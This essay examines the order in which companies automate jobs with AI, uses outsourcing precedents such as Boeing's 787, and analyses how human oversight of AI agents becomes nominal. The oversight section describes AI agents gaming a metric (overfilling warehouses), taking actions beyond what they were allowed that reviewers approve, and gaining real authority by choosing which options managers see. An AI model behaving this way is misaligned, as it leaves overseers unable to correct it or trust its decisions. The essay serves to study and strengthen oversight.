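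### Junior does not mean frontline

Neither study compares frontline workers with managers. An experienced programmer who supervises nobody is senior but does frontline work, while a 24-year-old warehouse shift leader is a junior manager. The studies show that exposed companies are hiring fewer beginners, which is some evidence that frontline office work is being automated first, but they don't show that middle managers are safe from automation.

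A hiring slowdown also affects beginners first, whatever its cause. A company usually recruits its planners from outside and promotes some of them to manager years later. If it stopped recruiting, the number of young planners would fall long before the number of managers did. Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond that firms have cut hiring of young workers in AI-exposed jobs by more than a general slowdown can explain. They also find a similar gap in jobs that don't require a college degree, where people tend to start work earlier.

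Many of the cuts to middle management described earlier came before AI agents could do much of a manager's work, so they don't show that management is being automated before frontline work. Companies are losing both junior workers and middle managers, but researchers have linked the loss of junior workers to AI much more closely.

### An AI that chooses experiments better than experts

Many people expect companies to automate judgment last, which would protect senior staff. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested one kind of judgment that research managers use often, the ability to decide which experiment to run next and what to conclude from the result.

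The test has eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing the data to train a language model on. The person or model being tested describes an experiment in words, and a separate AI agent, the same one for everyone, writes the code and reports the result. This keeps programming skill from affecting the score. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They paid the experts to study the relevant field beforehand and did not let them use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the standard for comparison.

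Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, needing about 17 hours of computing to match a result that took the expert 40. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but even the low end is above the best human attempts. An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, including computing, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

The best models' efficiency at reaching a good answer has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, regardless of the computing used, has doubled only about every 15 months.

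The experts were still better at telling real improvements from random variation. The best of them first measured how much the score varied when they repeated the same experiment, then ignored any later improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. A manager at the distributor who worked this way might roll out a new discount nationwide after one good week in one town.

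Lack of originality is a weaker objection. Jaffe and Sherburn found no truly new component in any of the 540 AI solutions they classified, but they found none in the experts' solutions either. Most experts combined known methods, as the better AI runs did.

### Does TasteVal show that judgment is no longer safe?

It shows that seniority alone won't protect a decision from automation. All eight problems had a clear score that the model could check quickly, and an executive seldom has one. In a variation on four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score and the rule for calculating it. Claude Opus 5's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. With so few problems, the drop could be chance, and the comparison puts the model at a disadvantage because the experts could see their scores. The drop does fit the results of the NovaMind simulation, where the effects of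 decisions arrived late and no AI chief executive matched a simple rule-based program.

TasteVal also gave everyone the problem to solve, while executives have to decide which problems to fund. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) came closer to testing that decision by asking six models to propose small experiments based on seven recent papers and rank them before anyone ran them. Another AI system then attempted all 415 experiments, and three AI auditors judged the results. The auditors rated 194 experiments as sound, valuable and new, and 73 of those as also going beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way.

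The models were worse at choosing among their own ideas. Their top choice matched the auditors' favorite more often than a random pick would have, but Kanke could not show that it was better than the experiment each model had written down first. Executives spend much of their time choosing among proposals, so this weakness is more relevant than a shortage of ideas would be.

People don't always agree on which proposals are best. Anthropic built a test from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, using experienced researchers' preferences as the right answers. It estimates that human researchers agree with those answers 77% of the time. With this much disagreement among experts, an executive may find it hard to prove whether she or an AI chooses better.

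How soon and how clearly a decision's results appear is a better guide than seniority to which work AI could take over first. Setting prices for an online shop is a senior person's job in many companies, but sales respond within days, so AI could take it over early. A junior buyer building trust with a new supplier may not know for years whether she did it well.

### The likely order in different companies

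The evidence suggests that the order depends on the kind of company. This evidence is fairly good for the first two rows of the table but thin for the others, which rest more on argument.

| Kind of company | Likely order | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Office-based, such as software or insurance | Junior office staff, then middle managers, then executives | Adopters of AI have hired fewer juniors while senior employment kept growing |
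| Short, measurable physical jobs, such as ride-hailing and delivery | Supervisors, then drivers and couriers | Software already assigns and monitors the work, and replacing the workers takes machines |
| Mixed, such as the parts distributor | Planners and clerks, then warehouse supervisors, then warehouse staff | Software can do the office work and the scheduling but not the lifting |
| Licensed professions, such as medicine | Assistants, with license holders last | The law requires a qualified person to sign |
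| New or very small businesses | Several levels at once | There are few existing staff or managers to replace |

Most established companies automate executives' jobs late because executives decide what to automate, their results take years to judge, and the law sometimes requires a person in the role. An executive can still approve whatever her AI system recommends.

### What each order does to a company

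If a company automates frontline work first, its managers lose the people who tell them what is happening. A clerk at the distributor might mention that a large garage has started paying late and its owner sounds worried. An agent could report the late payments more reliably than the clerk, but the manager would no longer have a second source to check the agent's account against.

The distributor would also run out of future managers. Today's purchasing manager probably learned the business as a planner. If the distributor stops hiring planners, it will have nobody to promote when she retires and will have to recruit from competitors, which may have stopped hiring planners too. An agent might then get her job because no qualified person is available, even if the agent isn't especially good at the work.

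If management is automated first, people take orders from software. They can still see what is happening and may notice a foolish instruction before it does much harm, as the Stockholm baristas did when Mona ordered eggs. But they need someone with the authority to overrule the software, and a courier who can lose her account for refusing jobs is in a weak position to object. Employment figures would barely change, because nearly everyone would still have a job. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, has written one scenario in which automation begins with management and another in which it begins with engineering.

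The order of automation also affects how easily a company can reverse it. If the distributor replaced its warehouse supervisors with software and regretted it, it could promote some of the warehouse staff, who still know the work. If it had replaced its planners instead, the purchasing manager would have to train new ones, and she may not have planned an order herself for ten years.

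## Outsourcing as a precedent for handing over an organization's functions

Companies handed whole functions to other companies long before they could hand them to AI, and some later found that they could not take the work back. A company can lose the ability to perform a function while keeping its name, customers and executives. Some differences between AI and an outside supplier make this loss harder to reverse.

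### The hollow corporation

In March 1986, *Business Week* warned that American manufacturers were becoming "hollow corporations", which keep their brands and contracts but hand most of their productive work to outside suppliers. Fujiwara (藤原) summarizes the magazine's examples in *hollow corporationの多面性* (1999). General Electric imported $1.4 billion of consumer electronics from Asia in 1985 to sell under its own name. Nike called itself a research, development and marketing company. A shoe it made in South Korea and sold for $45 would have cost more than $65 if made in the United States.

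Lewis Galoob Toys had gone furthest in outsourcing. It sold $58 million of toys with 115 employees, or about $504,000 per employee. Independent inventors and entertainment companies thought up most of the toys, and outside specialists did most of the design and engineering. About a dozen contractors in Hong Kong made and packed the toys, and passed the most labor-intensive work on to factories in China.

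*Business Week* accepted that outsourcing could make sense for each company but feared the combined effect on the American economy. Some suppliers had already begun competing with their customers. Tektronix had bought 20-inch color displays from Seiko, which then sold its own model for 20% less. An IBM senior vice president warned that companies would lose their understanding of how to use new technology, and eventually their ability to design products.

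The worst of this did not happen when predicted. Fujiwara observes that by the end of the 1990s, fast companies with networks of suppliers had overtaken the large Japanese manufacturers that still made most things themselves, although he thinks their use of suppliers was not the only reason.

### Make or buy

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase argued that companies exist because buying every service on the market would add costs, such as those of finding a supplier, agreeing on a price and checking the work. A company therefore does a job itself when that costs less than the supplier's price plus these added costs.

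Oliver Williamson later explained that some jobs are risky to outsource, mainly because they require investments that are useful in only one business relationship. Suppose the parts distributor hires a logistics company to plan its stock. Before signing, it can choose among ten bidders. Five years later, only the company it hired has a forecasting system built around its catalog, so that company can ask for 20% more. A contract offers limited protection because nobody can list in advance everything that might go wrong.

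### How a company loses a function

Hamel, Bettis and Bradley (1992), in *Outsourcing and industrial decline*, argued that badly judged outsourcing was contributing to the decline of Western companies. The harm usually comes from a series of decisions that each look sensible.

The distributor might begin by outsourcing routine reorders, which are dull and easy to specify. Because the logistics company plans stock for 40 distributors, it soon knows more than any one of them about which manufacturers deliver late. It offers to take over forecasting and then the choice of suppliers, and it may eventually open its own parts business. The title of MHL News' *Value Chain Climbing* (2015) refers to suppliers that gain skills by supplying a company and then compete with it.

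Ordinary accounting can speed up outsourcing. Hart-Smith, a Boeing engineer, points out in the internal paper *Out-Sourced Profits* (2001) that outsourcing creates new work, such as writing detailed specifications and sending staff to help suppliers. Companies tend to book the costs of this new work as overhead on the work they still do themselves, which makes their own work look expensive.

A hypothetical distributor spends $500,000 a year on each of three functions, plus $300,000 on shared costs such as buildings and computers. One outside firm offers to do the planning for $550,000, and another offers to handle returned parts for $600,000. Supervising each contract would cost $60,000.

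| Thousands of dollars a year | All in-house | Planning outsourced | Planning and returns outsourced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments to outside firms | 0 | 550 | 1,150 |
| Direct cost of in-house work | 1,500 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Shared costs and supervision | 300 | 360 | 420 |
| Total | 1,800 | 1,910 | 2,070 |
| Apparent cost of each function still in-house | 600 | 680 | 920 |

At the start, the offer for returns matches the in-house cost of $600,000. After the company outsources planning, the same offer seems to save $80,000, but accepting it raises the company's total costs by $160,000. The example assumes that the shared costs can't be cut. If outsourcing planning had let the company save $150,000 on buildings and computers, it would have been worthwhile.

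The company's own experts then leave, because there is little for them to do. Losing them matters even if the supplier is good. *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) argues that a company needs related knowledge to recognize the value of new outside information and to use it. The company gains much of that knowledge as a by-product of doing its own research and production, and brief exposure to a subject is not enough. If the logistics company recommends raising the reserve of brake pads from 200 sets to 500, a former planner would know what to ask, but an executive who has only read monthly summaries probably wouldn't.

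Cohen and Levinthal call the extreme case "lockout". A company that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never catch up, because it no longer notices the developments that would persuade it to invest again, and because each year away makes catching up more expensive. Hiring experts helps only partly, since much of what they need to know is specific to the company, unwritten, and learned on the job. Cohen and Levinthal add that a company can be locked out without ever having made an irrational decision.

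### Boeing's 787

Hart-Smith wrote his paper three years before Boeing launched the 787 airliner. He cited an earlier aircraft, the Douglas DC-10, on which he said the suppliers had made all the profits and the main manufacturer had absorbed the cost overruns. He expected that parts from different suppliers would not fit together, and asked where people would learn to write good specifications if the company no longer made anything. He had a personal interest in the question, as an engineer in the business whose work was being outsourced, but he supported buying parts from suppliers with better equipment.

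Engineers and managers who heard the lecture received it well, according to The Seattle Times' *Boeing buzzes about 'source' of work* (2003), but Boeing's leaders did not take the advice. Boeing outsourced more than half of the 787's structure, with pieces to be made in six countries, according to *Flying high with outsourcing* (2006), a blog post about a *Forbes* article. Kawasaki in Japan made the fixed trailing edge of the wing, and Korean Air made the wingtips. Italy's Alenia and the American company Vought shared the horizontal stabilizer and part of the fuselage. Boeing's own plant at Frederickson made the vertical tail. Boeing presented itself as a systems integrator, a company that combines other companies' components, much as Dell did with computers.

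Some sections of the 787 reached Boeing's assembly line unfinished, and workers there had to complete them. The first customer received its aircraft in September 2011 instead of May 2008. *An Integrated Outsourcing Framework*, a study of the causes, calls this delay the longest of any program in the company's history up to then. A 2011 newspaper report, reposted on a forum as *Boeing outsourcing the 787 cost us between 12-18 billion*, blames outsourcing for $12 billion to $18 billion in costs. Outsourcing probably doesn't deserve all the blame, because the 787 was also the first large airliner made mostly of composite materials, and new technology often causes delays wherever the work is done.

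Boeing bought back some of the work it had outsourced. In 2009 it paid Vought about $1 billion, including forgiven advances, for the South Carolina factory that made rear fuselage sections. Boeing had also sold its Wichita operations in 2005 for about $900 million. They became Spirit AeroSystems, which made the 787's forward fuselage, and in 2024 Boeing agreed to buy Spirit for $4.7 billion in shares. The business had grown in the meantime, which explains part of the difference in price, but the purchase still shows how expensive it can be to reverse outsourcing.

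### Dell and Asus

Clayton Christensen, a Harvard professor known for his work on why successful companies fail, often told a story about Dell and the Taiwanese company Asus. Phua (2013), who heard him tell it, recalls that Dell outsourced its motherboards to Asus, then its logistics, and finally the design of its computers. Each step made Dell more profitable because its costs fell while its sales stayed the same. Asus then launched computers under its own brand and became a serious competitor.

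The story fits the process described above so well that it deserves some suspicion. *The Greek Tragedy of Dell and ASUS* takes it from Christensen's book *How Will You Measure Your Life?*, and the other common retellings also come from him. These accounts don't give the dates or values of the contracts, which would show how much work Dell handed over and when. Dell also bought many of its laptops from other Taiwanese manufacturers, such as Quanta and Compal, so Asus was never its only source.

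As the story says, Asus started with motherboards and later sold successful laptops of its own. But in 2024 Dell still shipped roughly twice as many personal computers as Asus, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that outsourcing left Dell an empty brand. Dell also had a good reason to buy components. *Beating the Clock*, a study of the industry in the late 1990s, describes a business in which companies that were slow to produce and deliver easily lost ground to faster rivals. The story is a useful illustration of how a company might lose a function, but it is weak evidence that Dell lost one.

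### Companies that outsource production and keep control

Apple has other companies assemble nearly all of its phones, yet few people would call it hollow. It designs the phones, their main processors and their operating system. It also sends engineers to its suppliers' factories and often pays for the machinery there. Nike has also relied on outside factories for decades while keeping design and marketing. Both companies still know enough about production to tell suppliers what they want and notice when a supplier fails to deliver it.

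Studies of performance are also mixed. Research across companies has found no significant direct effect of outsourcing on performance, with results that depended on the firm's strategy and how fast its market was changing. What a company outsources seems to matter more. Quality Magazine's *Outsourcing may lead to failure in tough times and in good* reports on research led by Lyda Bigelow at the University of Utah, which found that companies were more likely to fail if they outsourced components critical to their competitive position. In an earlier study by the team, failure rates rose by 5% to 70%, depending on the risk involved, so a 10% failure rate would become 10.5% to 17%. Companies already in trouble may be quicker to outsource important work, which would make outsourcing look more dangerous than it is.

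### How AI compares with a supplier

| | Outside supplier | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of reversal | High if the company sold its factories | Little equipment to buy back, but staff to hire and train |
| Loss of in-house skill | Skill moves to the supplier's employees | Skill may disappear from the whole industry |
| Dependence on a few suppliers | Varies, and often grows after the contract starts | A few companies build the strongest models, but switching between them can be quick |
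| Liability | The contract can make the supplier pay for its mistakes | The company usually answers to its customers, and the AI developer's terms often limit what it can recover |

Money may be the smaller obstacle to reversing a handover. Suppose the distributor replaced its ten planners with AI and now wants to hire people again. It pays each new planner $55,000 a year, and they work at half speed on average during their first year. The company loses $275,000 worth of work, or about 1.4% of its annual payroll. It can afford that, but it also needs somebody who can train the new planners.

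Being able to change suppliers can hide this problem. If one AI developer doubles its prices, the distributor might move its agents to another developer's model within weeks, but it would still be unable to do the work without AI. A company that buys critical technology from outside also risks its rivals buying the same thing. The Systems Thinker's *Are Your Decisions Today Creating Your Future Competitors?* illustrates this with IBM's personal computer. If every distributor uses the same purchasing agent, none of them gains an advantage from it.

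Liability is clearer than one might expect for such a new technology. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about fares, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The sum was only about 800 Canadian dollars, but a company whose agents make the same mistake with 100,000 customers could owe far more.

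### Where the precedent fails

When a company outsources work, the supplier's employees have the skill, and the company may be able to get it back. When Boeing bought Vought's factory, for example, it also got workers who knew how to make the fuselage sections. But if all distributors replace their planners with AI, there may be no company left from which to hire or buy the skill.

People at a supplier also have their own interests, which contracts are meant to limit. They may pad an invoice, but may also call to ask whether an odd order is a mistake. An AI agent has no wages to protect and no plan to open a rival business. The company that built it might have such a plan, and would be well placed to carry it out if it had access to its customers' records.

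The largest difference is that AI can also judge the work. A company that outsourced its planning still needed a person to judge the supplier, even if that person gradually came to know less about planning. With AI, the distributor can have one agent plan the stock and another assess the plan. This could weaken Cohen and Levinthal's argument, because a company that lacks expertise can ask an AI system to explain a field, compare suppliers or train new staff. But someone still has to decide whether to trust the assessment, especially if both agents run on the same model.

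AI can also be copied instantly. A supplier needs years to hire people and build factories, so its customers have time to notice what they are losing. Once an agent can plan stock for one distributor, its developer can offer it to hundreds the next day, and any fault would spread just as quickly. But copying also makes some checks cheap. Few companies could afford to hire three logistics firms for one job, but a distributor could have three different models plan the same order. It could also run an agent alongside its planners for six months before relying on it.

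### What companies kept longest

Companies that outsourced most of their production usually still decided what to sell, what name to sell it under, and which suppliers to use. In the 1990s, for example, American electronics brands handed production to specialized manufacturers but kept product definition, design and marketing largely in-house. Even Galoob, which bought most of its ideas and designs from outsiders, still chose which toys to sell and managed relationships with the people who made them.

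If companies treat AI as they have treated outsourcing, executives will hand over purchasing and scheduling long before they hand over the budget or the choice of products and AI supplier. This fits the other reasons to expect executives' jobs to be automated late. But the precedent is weaker than it looks, because companies kept these decisions partly because no supplier could make them as well, and a capable AI system might. Executives can also keep the right to decide after they have lost the knowledge to decide well, and they may then run the company in name only.

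Companies have also kept the wrong work in-house. Boeing kept final assembly, which Hart-Smith considered one of the least profitable jobs in aircraft manufacturing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *787 Dreamliner teaches Boeing costly lesson on outsourcing*. By contrast, IBM at first bought many of the parts for its personal computer to get the product out quickly, then spent hundreds of millions of dollars on automated factories to make the important ones itself.

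A distributor could do something similar on a small scale by keeping two of its ten planners and having them plan a tenth of the orders without AI. Their wages would total $110,000 a year. The company could then compare the agent's plans with theirs, and the two planners could train others if it ever wanted to take the work back.

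## When human direction becomes nominal

Human direction becomes nominal when people keep formal authority over an AI but almost never change what it decides. This can happen without anyone giving up a title, either because the AI makes more decisions than people can examine or because the people examining them can no longer recognize a bad one. A distributor that keeps two planners can still take its purchasing back from AI, but a company in this position might keep only the right to do so.

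### A model of formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) describes a principal, such as an executive, who has the right to decide, and an agent who investigates the options and recommends one. In economics, an agent is anyone who acts on a principal's behalf, so the word covers employees and software. The principal can always overrule the agent. But if she knows much less about the options than the agent does, she does better to accept the recommendation than to guess, and the agent has real authority.

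In the model, the principal learns which option suits her best with probability E, and the agent learns which option it prefers with probability e. Each decision can go three ways:

- With probability E, the principal knows the options and picks her favorite, which is worth B to her.
- With probability (1 − E)e, only the agent knows, and its choice stands. On average this is worth αB to her, where α is a number up to 1 that measures how far the agent's favorite also serves her.
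- With probability (1 − E)(1 − e), neither knows, and they do nothing.

Before the cost of her effort, her expected benefit is therefore EB + (1 − E)eαB.

Suppose the distributor's AI makes 800 decisions a day about orders, prices and deliveries, and one executive reviews them. If each review takes her 12 minutes, she can examine 40 decisions in an eight-hour day, so E is 40 ÷ 800, or 0.05. If e is 0.9, the AI's choice stands in 0.95 × 0.9 = 85.5% of cases. The table shows the company's gains with different amounts of reviewing, excluding the reviewers' wages.

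| Decisions that people examine each day | Benefit if α = 0.9 | Benefit if α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81B | 0.27B |
| 40 (one executive) | 0.82B | 0.31B |
| 200 (all five executives, doing nothing else) | 0.86B | 0.45B |
| 800 (20 full-time reviewers) | B | B |

Nominal direction does little harm when the AI's choices suit the company, but a great deal when they don't. When α is 0.9, the executive's whole day of reviewing adds only about 0.01B per decision, so the company would lose little if she stopped. When α is 0.3, people would have to examine about 600 of the 800 decisions to do as well as they would with a well-matched AI and one reviewer.

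The model also explains why a sensible executive would stop reviewing the agent's decisions. Examining one more decision is worth (1 − αe)B to her, which is 0.73B when α is 0.3 but only 0.19B when it is 0.9. She therefore supervises less as the agent becomes more capable and its aims come closer to hers. In the model she knows α, but at the distributor she can learn it only by reviewing decisions. Suppose the executives start judging the purchasing agent by how rarely a part runs out, and it begins to overfill the warehouses. If the executive who reviews its decisions now approves them all unread, a drop in α from 0.9 to 0.3 could reduce the benefit from 0.81B to 0.27B without any change in the approval log.

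A small random sample would catch a change this large. In one version of the model, α is the chance that both sides prefer the same option. Among 40 decisions for which the AI had found its favorite option, the executive would disagree with about four if α were 0.9 and about 28 if it were 0.3. She could then correct the agent's instructions, which would improve all 800 decisions. But sampling is a poor defense against rare disasters. If one decision a day could ruin the company, a random sample of 40 would include it only one day in 20.

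### Where the model fits AI badly

Aghion and Tirole's model assumes that all the options look alike until somebody investigates, and that at least one is bad enough to make guessing unwise. Whoever investigates learns either everything about the options or nothing. The agent's preferred option benefits the principal on average, so the basic model leaves out agents whose proposals would usually harm her. A company whose AI might sign a disastrous contract could end up with much less than 0.31B.

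The distributor example also assumes that every decision is worth the same. In practice, the executive would look at the largest decisions first. If her 40 decisions accounted for half the total value, the benefit with α at 0.3 would roughly double, to about 0.64B. Aghion and Tirole describe superiors who build a reputation for stepping in only on important matters. They distinguish this from rubber-stamping because such a superior knows what she is letting pass.

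People and AI differ most in how supervision affects their effort. A human agent who expects his boss to overrule him has less reason to investigate, which is a hidden drawback of supervision. Aghion and Tirole conclude that the best-run organization always gives its managers somewhat too much to supervise, because an overloaded boss can't interfere much and her staff show more initiative. An AI agent doesn't try less hard when a manager overrules it, so overloading the manager probably just makes supervision worse.

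An AI agent also lacks some of the motives, such as career advancement and perks, that make a human agent's favorite differ from the principal's. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests that most current AI agents have no hidden agenda but may still act against their users' wishes because of flaws in how developers aligned them. α can therefore be low even when an agent has no hidden agenda.

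Deadlines also strengthen the agent's position. In the model, a principal with little time before an opportunity passes checks only briefly, and may not check at all if she trusts the agent enough. If a supplier's AI offers brake pads at a price that lasts five minutes, the distributor's AI will usually have to answer without consulting a person.

### Why reviewers miss mistakes even when they have time

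Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a more favorable view of AI. At the distributor, approving an order takes one click, while rejecting it may mean writing a new one.

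Engineers faced this problem long before modern AI. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, studied industrial plant operators who had gone from running a process to watching a computer run it. The designers expected them to take over when something went wrong. But skills fade without practice, so a formerly expert operator who has only watched for years may be a novice when the alarm sounds. She also needs more skill than usual at that point, because the process is already behaving abnormally.

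Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Some plants made operators write down the readings to keep them attentive, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Requiring people to click "approve" on an AI's decisions may not keep them attentive either.

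Operators also lose situation awareness, an up-to-date understanding of what is going on. In plants run by hand, operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has only been watching lacks that feel and takes longer to decide what to do after a failure. If the distributor's purchasing agent broke down one morning, the manager might know how to order brake pads but not that a supplier was on strike or that three late deliveries were already on the road.

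Bainbridge's most serious objection applies even to a perfectly alert supervisor. Companies install a computer because it decides better or faster than a person, and then ask a person to check its decisions. The checker can judge only whether the decisions look acceptable. If human judgment wasn't good enough to make them, it may not be good enough to check them.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend this argument to AI agents. They point out that the user has to approve a stream of requests and follow a plan that changes as she reads, while doing her own work. People develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve. Long-term use of AI can also erode the critical thinking that good supervision requires.

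Companies can slow the loss of skill, but doing so has drawbacks. Bainbridge suggested giving operators hands-on control for a short period in every shift. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans use a model to show that an employer who needs a person to keep learning about the choices may give that person the decision, and may even invest less in making the AI reliable. The distributor would accept some worse orders so that its manager still knows the business.

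### How many mistakes people catch

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) gives a rough idea of how well people supervise agents. One group of participants reviewed an agent's actions one at a time, including some that went beyond what it should have been doing. In the first batch of participants, 34 people in this group saw 238 such actions and approved 96 of them, or 40%. If the distributor's executive approved such actions at the same rate, her 40 daily reviews would be worth about 24 careful ones, and E would be 0.03 instead of 0.05.

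In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks and an agent that worked correctly, failed visibly, or introduced a defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling confident. Many spent effort on general checks that could not have revealed the problem. In earlier interviews, one regular user of AI said they stopped evaluating its work after it had done well for a while.

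Human reviewers also miss many mistakes made by other people. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites controlled trials in which scientific reviewers found only a quarter to a third of the errors or weaknesses that experimenters had put in a manuscript. Training helped little. The purchasing manager may have missed many of her planners' mistakes before the company had AI, so it would be unfair to compare human supervision of AI with a perfect check.

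Human oversight can also be valuable when the human catches few of the errors. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) reports that the human overseeing a team of AI agents caught 12%, 12% and 26% of the specialist agents' errors in three experiments. The agents found many errors themselves by reading code and logs. The human often caught problems that required scientific judgment, such as a shift in the measurements from one type of structure toward another.

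Better tools help with some reviews. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people who check court cases against a list of legal requirements. It pointed them to the relevant passages, raised their accuracy by 6%, and cut their time by more than 25%. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display of an agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. The legal reviewers had a fixed list to check, while the participants in the second study changed their ideas of a correct answer as they worked. Reviewing a brake-pad order is more like the legal task, while reviewing a choice of supplier is more like the task in the second study.

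These results may not all hold in a company. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks. A purchasing manager could be more careful than a volunteer in an experiment because she knows her suppliers and may lose her bonus over a bad order, or less careful because she reviews orders every day for years.

### The signature and the blame

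Many laws and company policies respond to the risks of AI by requiring a person to oversee it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examined 41 such policies for governments and found two flaws. The evidence suggests that people can't provide the oversight these policies require, and the policies then make faulty algorithms seem acceptable because a human is supposedly in charge. If a rule restricts only fully automated decisions, an agency can also escape it by adding a person who approves the results without checking them.

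Green proposes that institutions take on the burden instead. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its supervisors can do what it asks of them. A company could adopt the same rule. Before letting an agent order parts, the distributor would test whether the purchasing manager can tell the agent's good orders from its bad ones.

The person who signs may be blamed for decisions she didn't control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares her to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that she protects the technology's reputation by taking the blame. One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, where operators shut off backup pumps because they thought too much water was flowing. Newspapers mainly blamed human error, although the control room had no direct indicator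 of the water level that mattered and managers had ignored a recurring fault in the filters.

Elish acknowledges that the operators made the accident worse, but she criticizes the coverage for giving much less attention to the designers and managers who had left them without the right information. At the distributor, a purchasing manager who approved 10,000 orders a month in under a minute each would be responsible on paper for all of them. Investigators who looked only at her approvals would miss whoever decided how many orders she had to review.

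A company may have a reason to keep a person whose approval is only nominal. Her approval satisfies rules that require a human to sign off, and she gives customers and courts someone to hold responsible. The number of people with approval rights could therefore stay the same long after they have lost their influence.

### Five practical tests

An organization can ask five questions to find out whether its people still direct an AI system. Mitchell and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act already expects people who oversee high-risk systems to monitor them, interpret their outputs, and override or reverse them. The last question below goes further than the Act does.

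- **Can people see what the AI decides?** This includes decisions to do nothing, such as an order that the agent chose not to place.
- **Can they understand it?** A manager should be able to take a finished order and explain why the agent chose that supplier and that quantity.
- **Can they refuse it?** They need the time, the knowledge and the standing to say no, as well as a button.
- **Can they reverse it?** Somebody has to be able to cancel the order or undo the price change at a tolerable cost.
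- **Can they run the firm without the AI?** If they can't, a threat to switch it off is empty.

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) suggest ways to measure some of this. A company can pick finished jobs at random and ask reviewers to reconstruct what happened, why, and where they could have stepped in. It can also put known mistakes into the approval queue and count how many the reviewers catch. If the company plants 20 bad orders and the purchasing manager rejects 18, she is almost certainly still reading them. The company should plant mistakes sparingly, since Bainbridge warned that operators stop trusting a system whose failures someone has artificially increased.

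The cost of reversing a decision affects who is really in charge, even when everyone's rights stay the same. Aghion and Tirole describe a principal who lets an agent proceed and can stop the project later, at a cost. She steps in only when the loss from continuing would exceed that cost. If canceling an order costs the distributor $3,000, a sensible manager won't cancel it over a mistake that would cost less.

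The next table applies the questions to the distributor at each step. The answers are judgments about a typical company of this kind, and good tools or careful planning could improve several of them.

| Step | See | Understand | Refuse | Reverse | Run without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistance to staff | Yes, the planner reads each draft | Yes, she knows the parts and suppliers | Yes, she can rewrite it | Yes, nothing goes out before she sends it | Yes, more slowly |
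| 2. Replacement of workers | Yes, but perhaps not the options the agent dropped | Mostly, while the manager remembers the work | Yes, if she has few enough orders | Usually, for a fee | Only after hiring and training planners |
| 3. Replacement of middle managers | Mainly summaries and broken limits | Partly, since executives may never have done the job | Only the cases that reach them | Often too late, because the orders have gone out | Probably not for months |
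| 4. Replacement of executives | Only what the AI reports, unless the board investigates | Rarely | The board can refuse a large deal or dismiss the AI | Sometimes, but not a closed warehouse | Only by rebuilding the management |

A company can fail some of the tests while passing others. The distributor might keep a perfect record of every decision but have nobody who knows enough to interpret it, much as some manufacturers kept receiving reports from suppliers they could no longer judge. A new company with three products might pass most of the tests even with an AI chief executive, because its owner can still understand the whole business.

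### At which step does direction become nominal?

One answer is that people eventually lose control if AI replaces the frontline workers, since future managers will not have done the work themselves. Bainbridge noted a worry that automated plants were relying on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, which the next generation would not have. On this view, the loss comes some time after the second step, because the current purchasing manager can still judge an order but her successor might not be able to. But a company has years to train the successor another way.

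The distributor's capacity to review the AI's decisions depends mostly on its 27 middle managers. If each could examine 40 decisions a day, together they could examine 1,080, more than the 800 the AI makes. Once they have gone, the five executives could examine at most 200, a quarter of the AI's decisions, even if they did nothing else. Middle managers have other work, so the actual drop would start from a lower level, but it would still be steep.

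A second AI could choose which cases deserve the executives' attention. This would let them oversee much more in the same time, but the AI would also decide which cases they never see. Adding more AI reviewers may not help much. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that a panel of nine AI judges made the same mistakes so often that it was worth only about two independent votes.

Others would place the change when executives merely approve goals and limits that an AI proposes. Until then, people still choose these, and even an AI that ordered every brake pad would work within a budget that a person set. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority to AI. It argues that a system can gain real authority by choosing which options managers see and how it presents the trade-offs, even if they still sign off. For example, an executive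 might pick from three strategies that an AI wrote. If the board then approves her choice from an AI-written summary, it may be that none of the company's goals came from a person.

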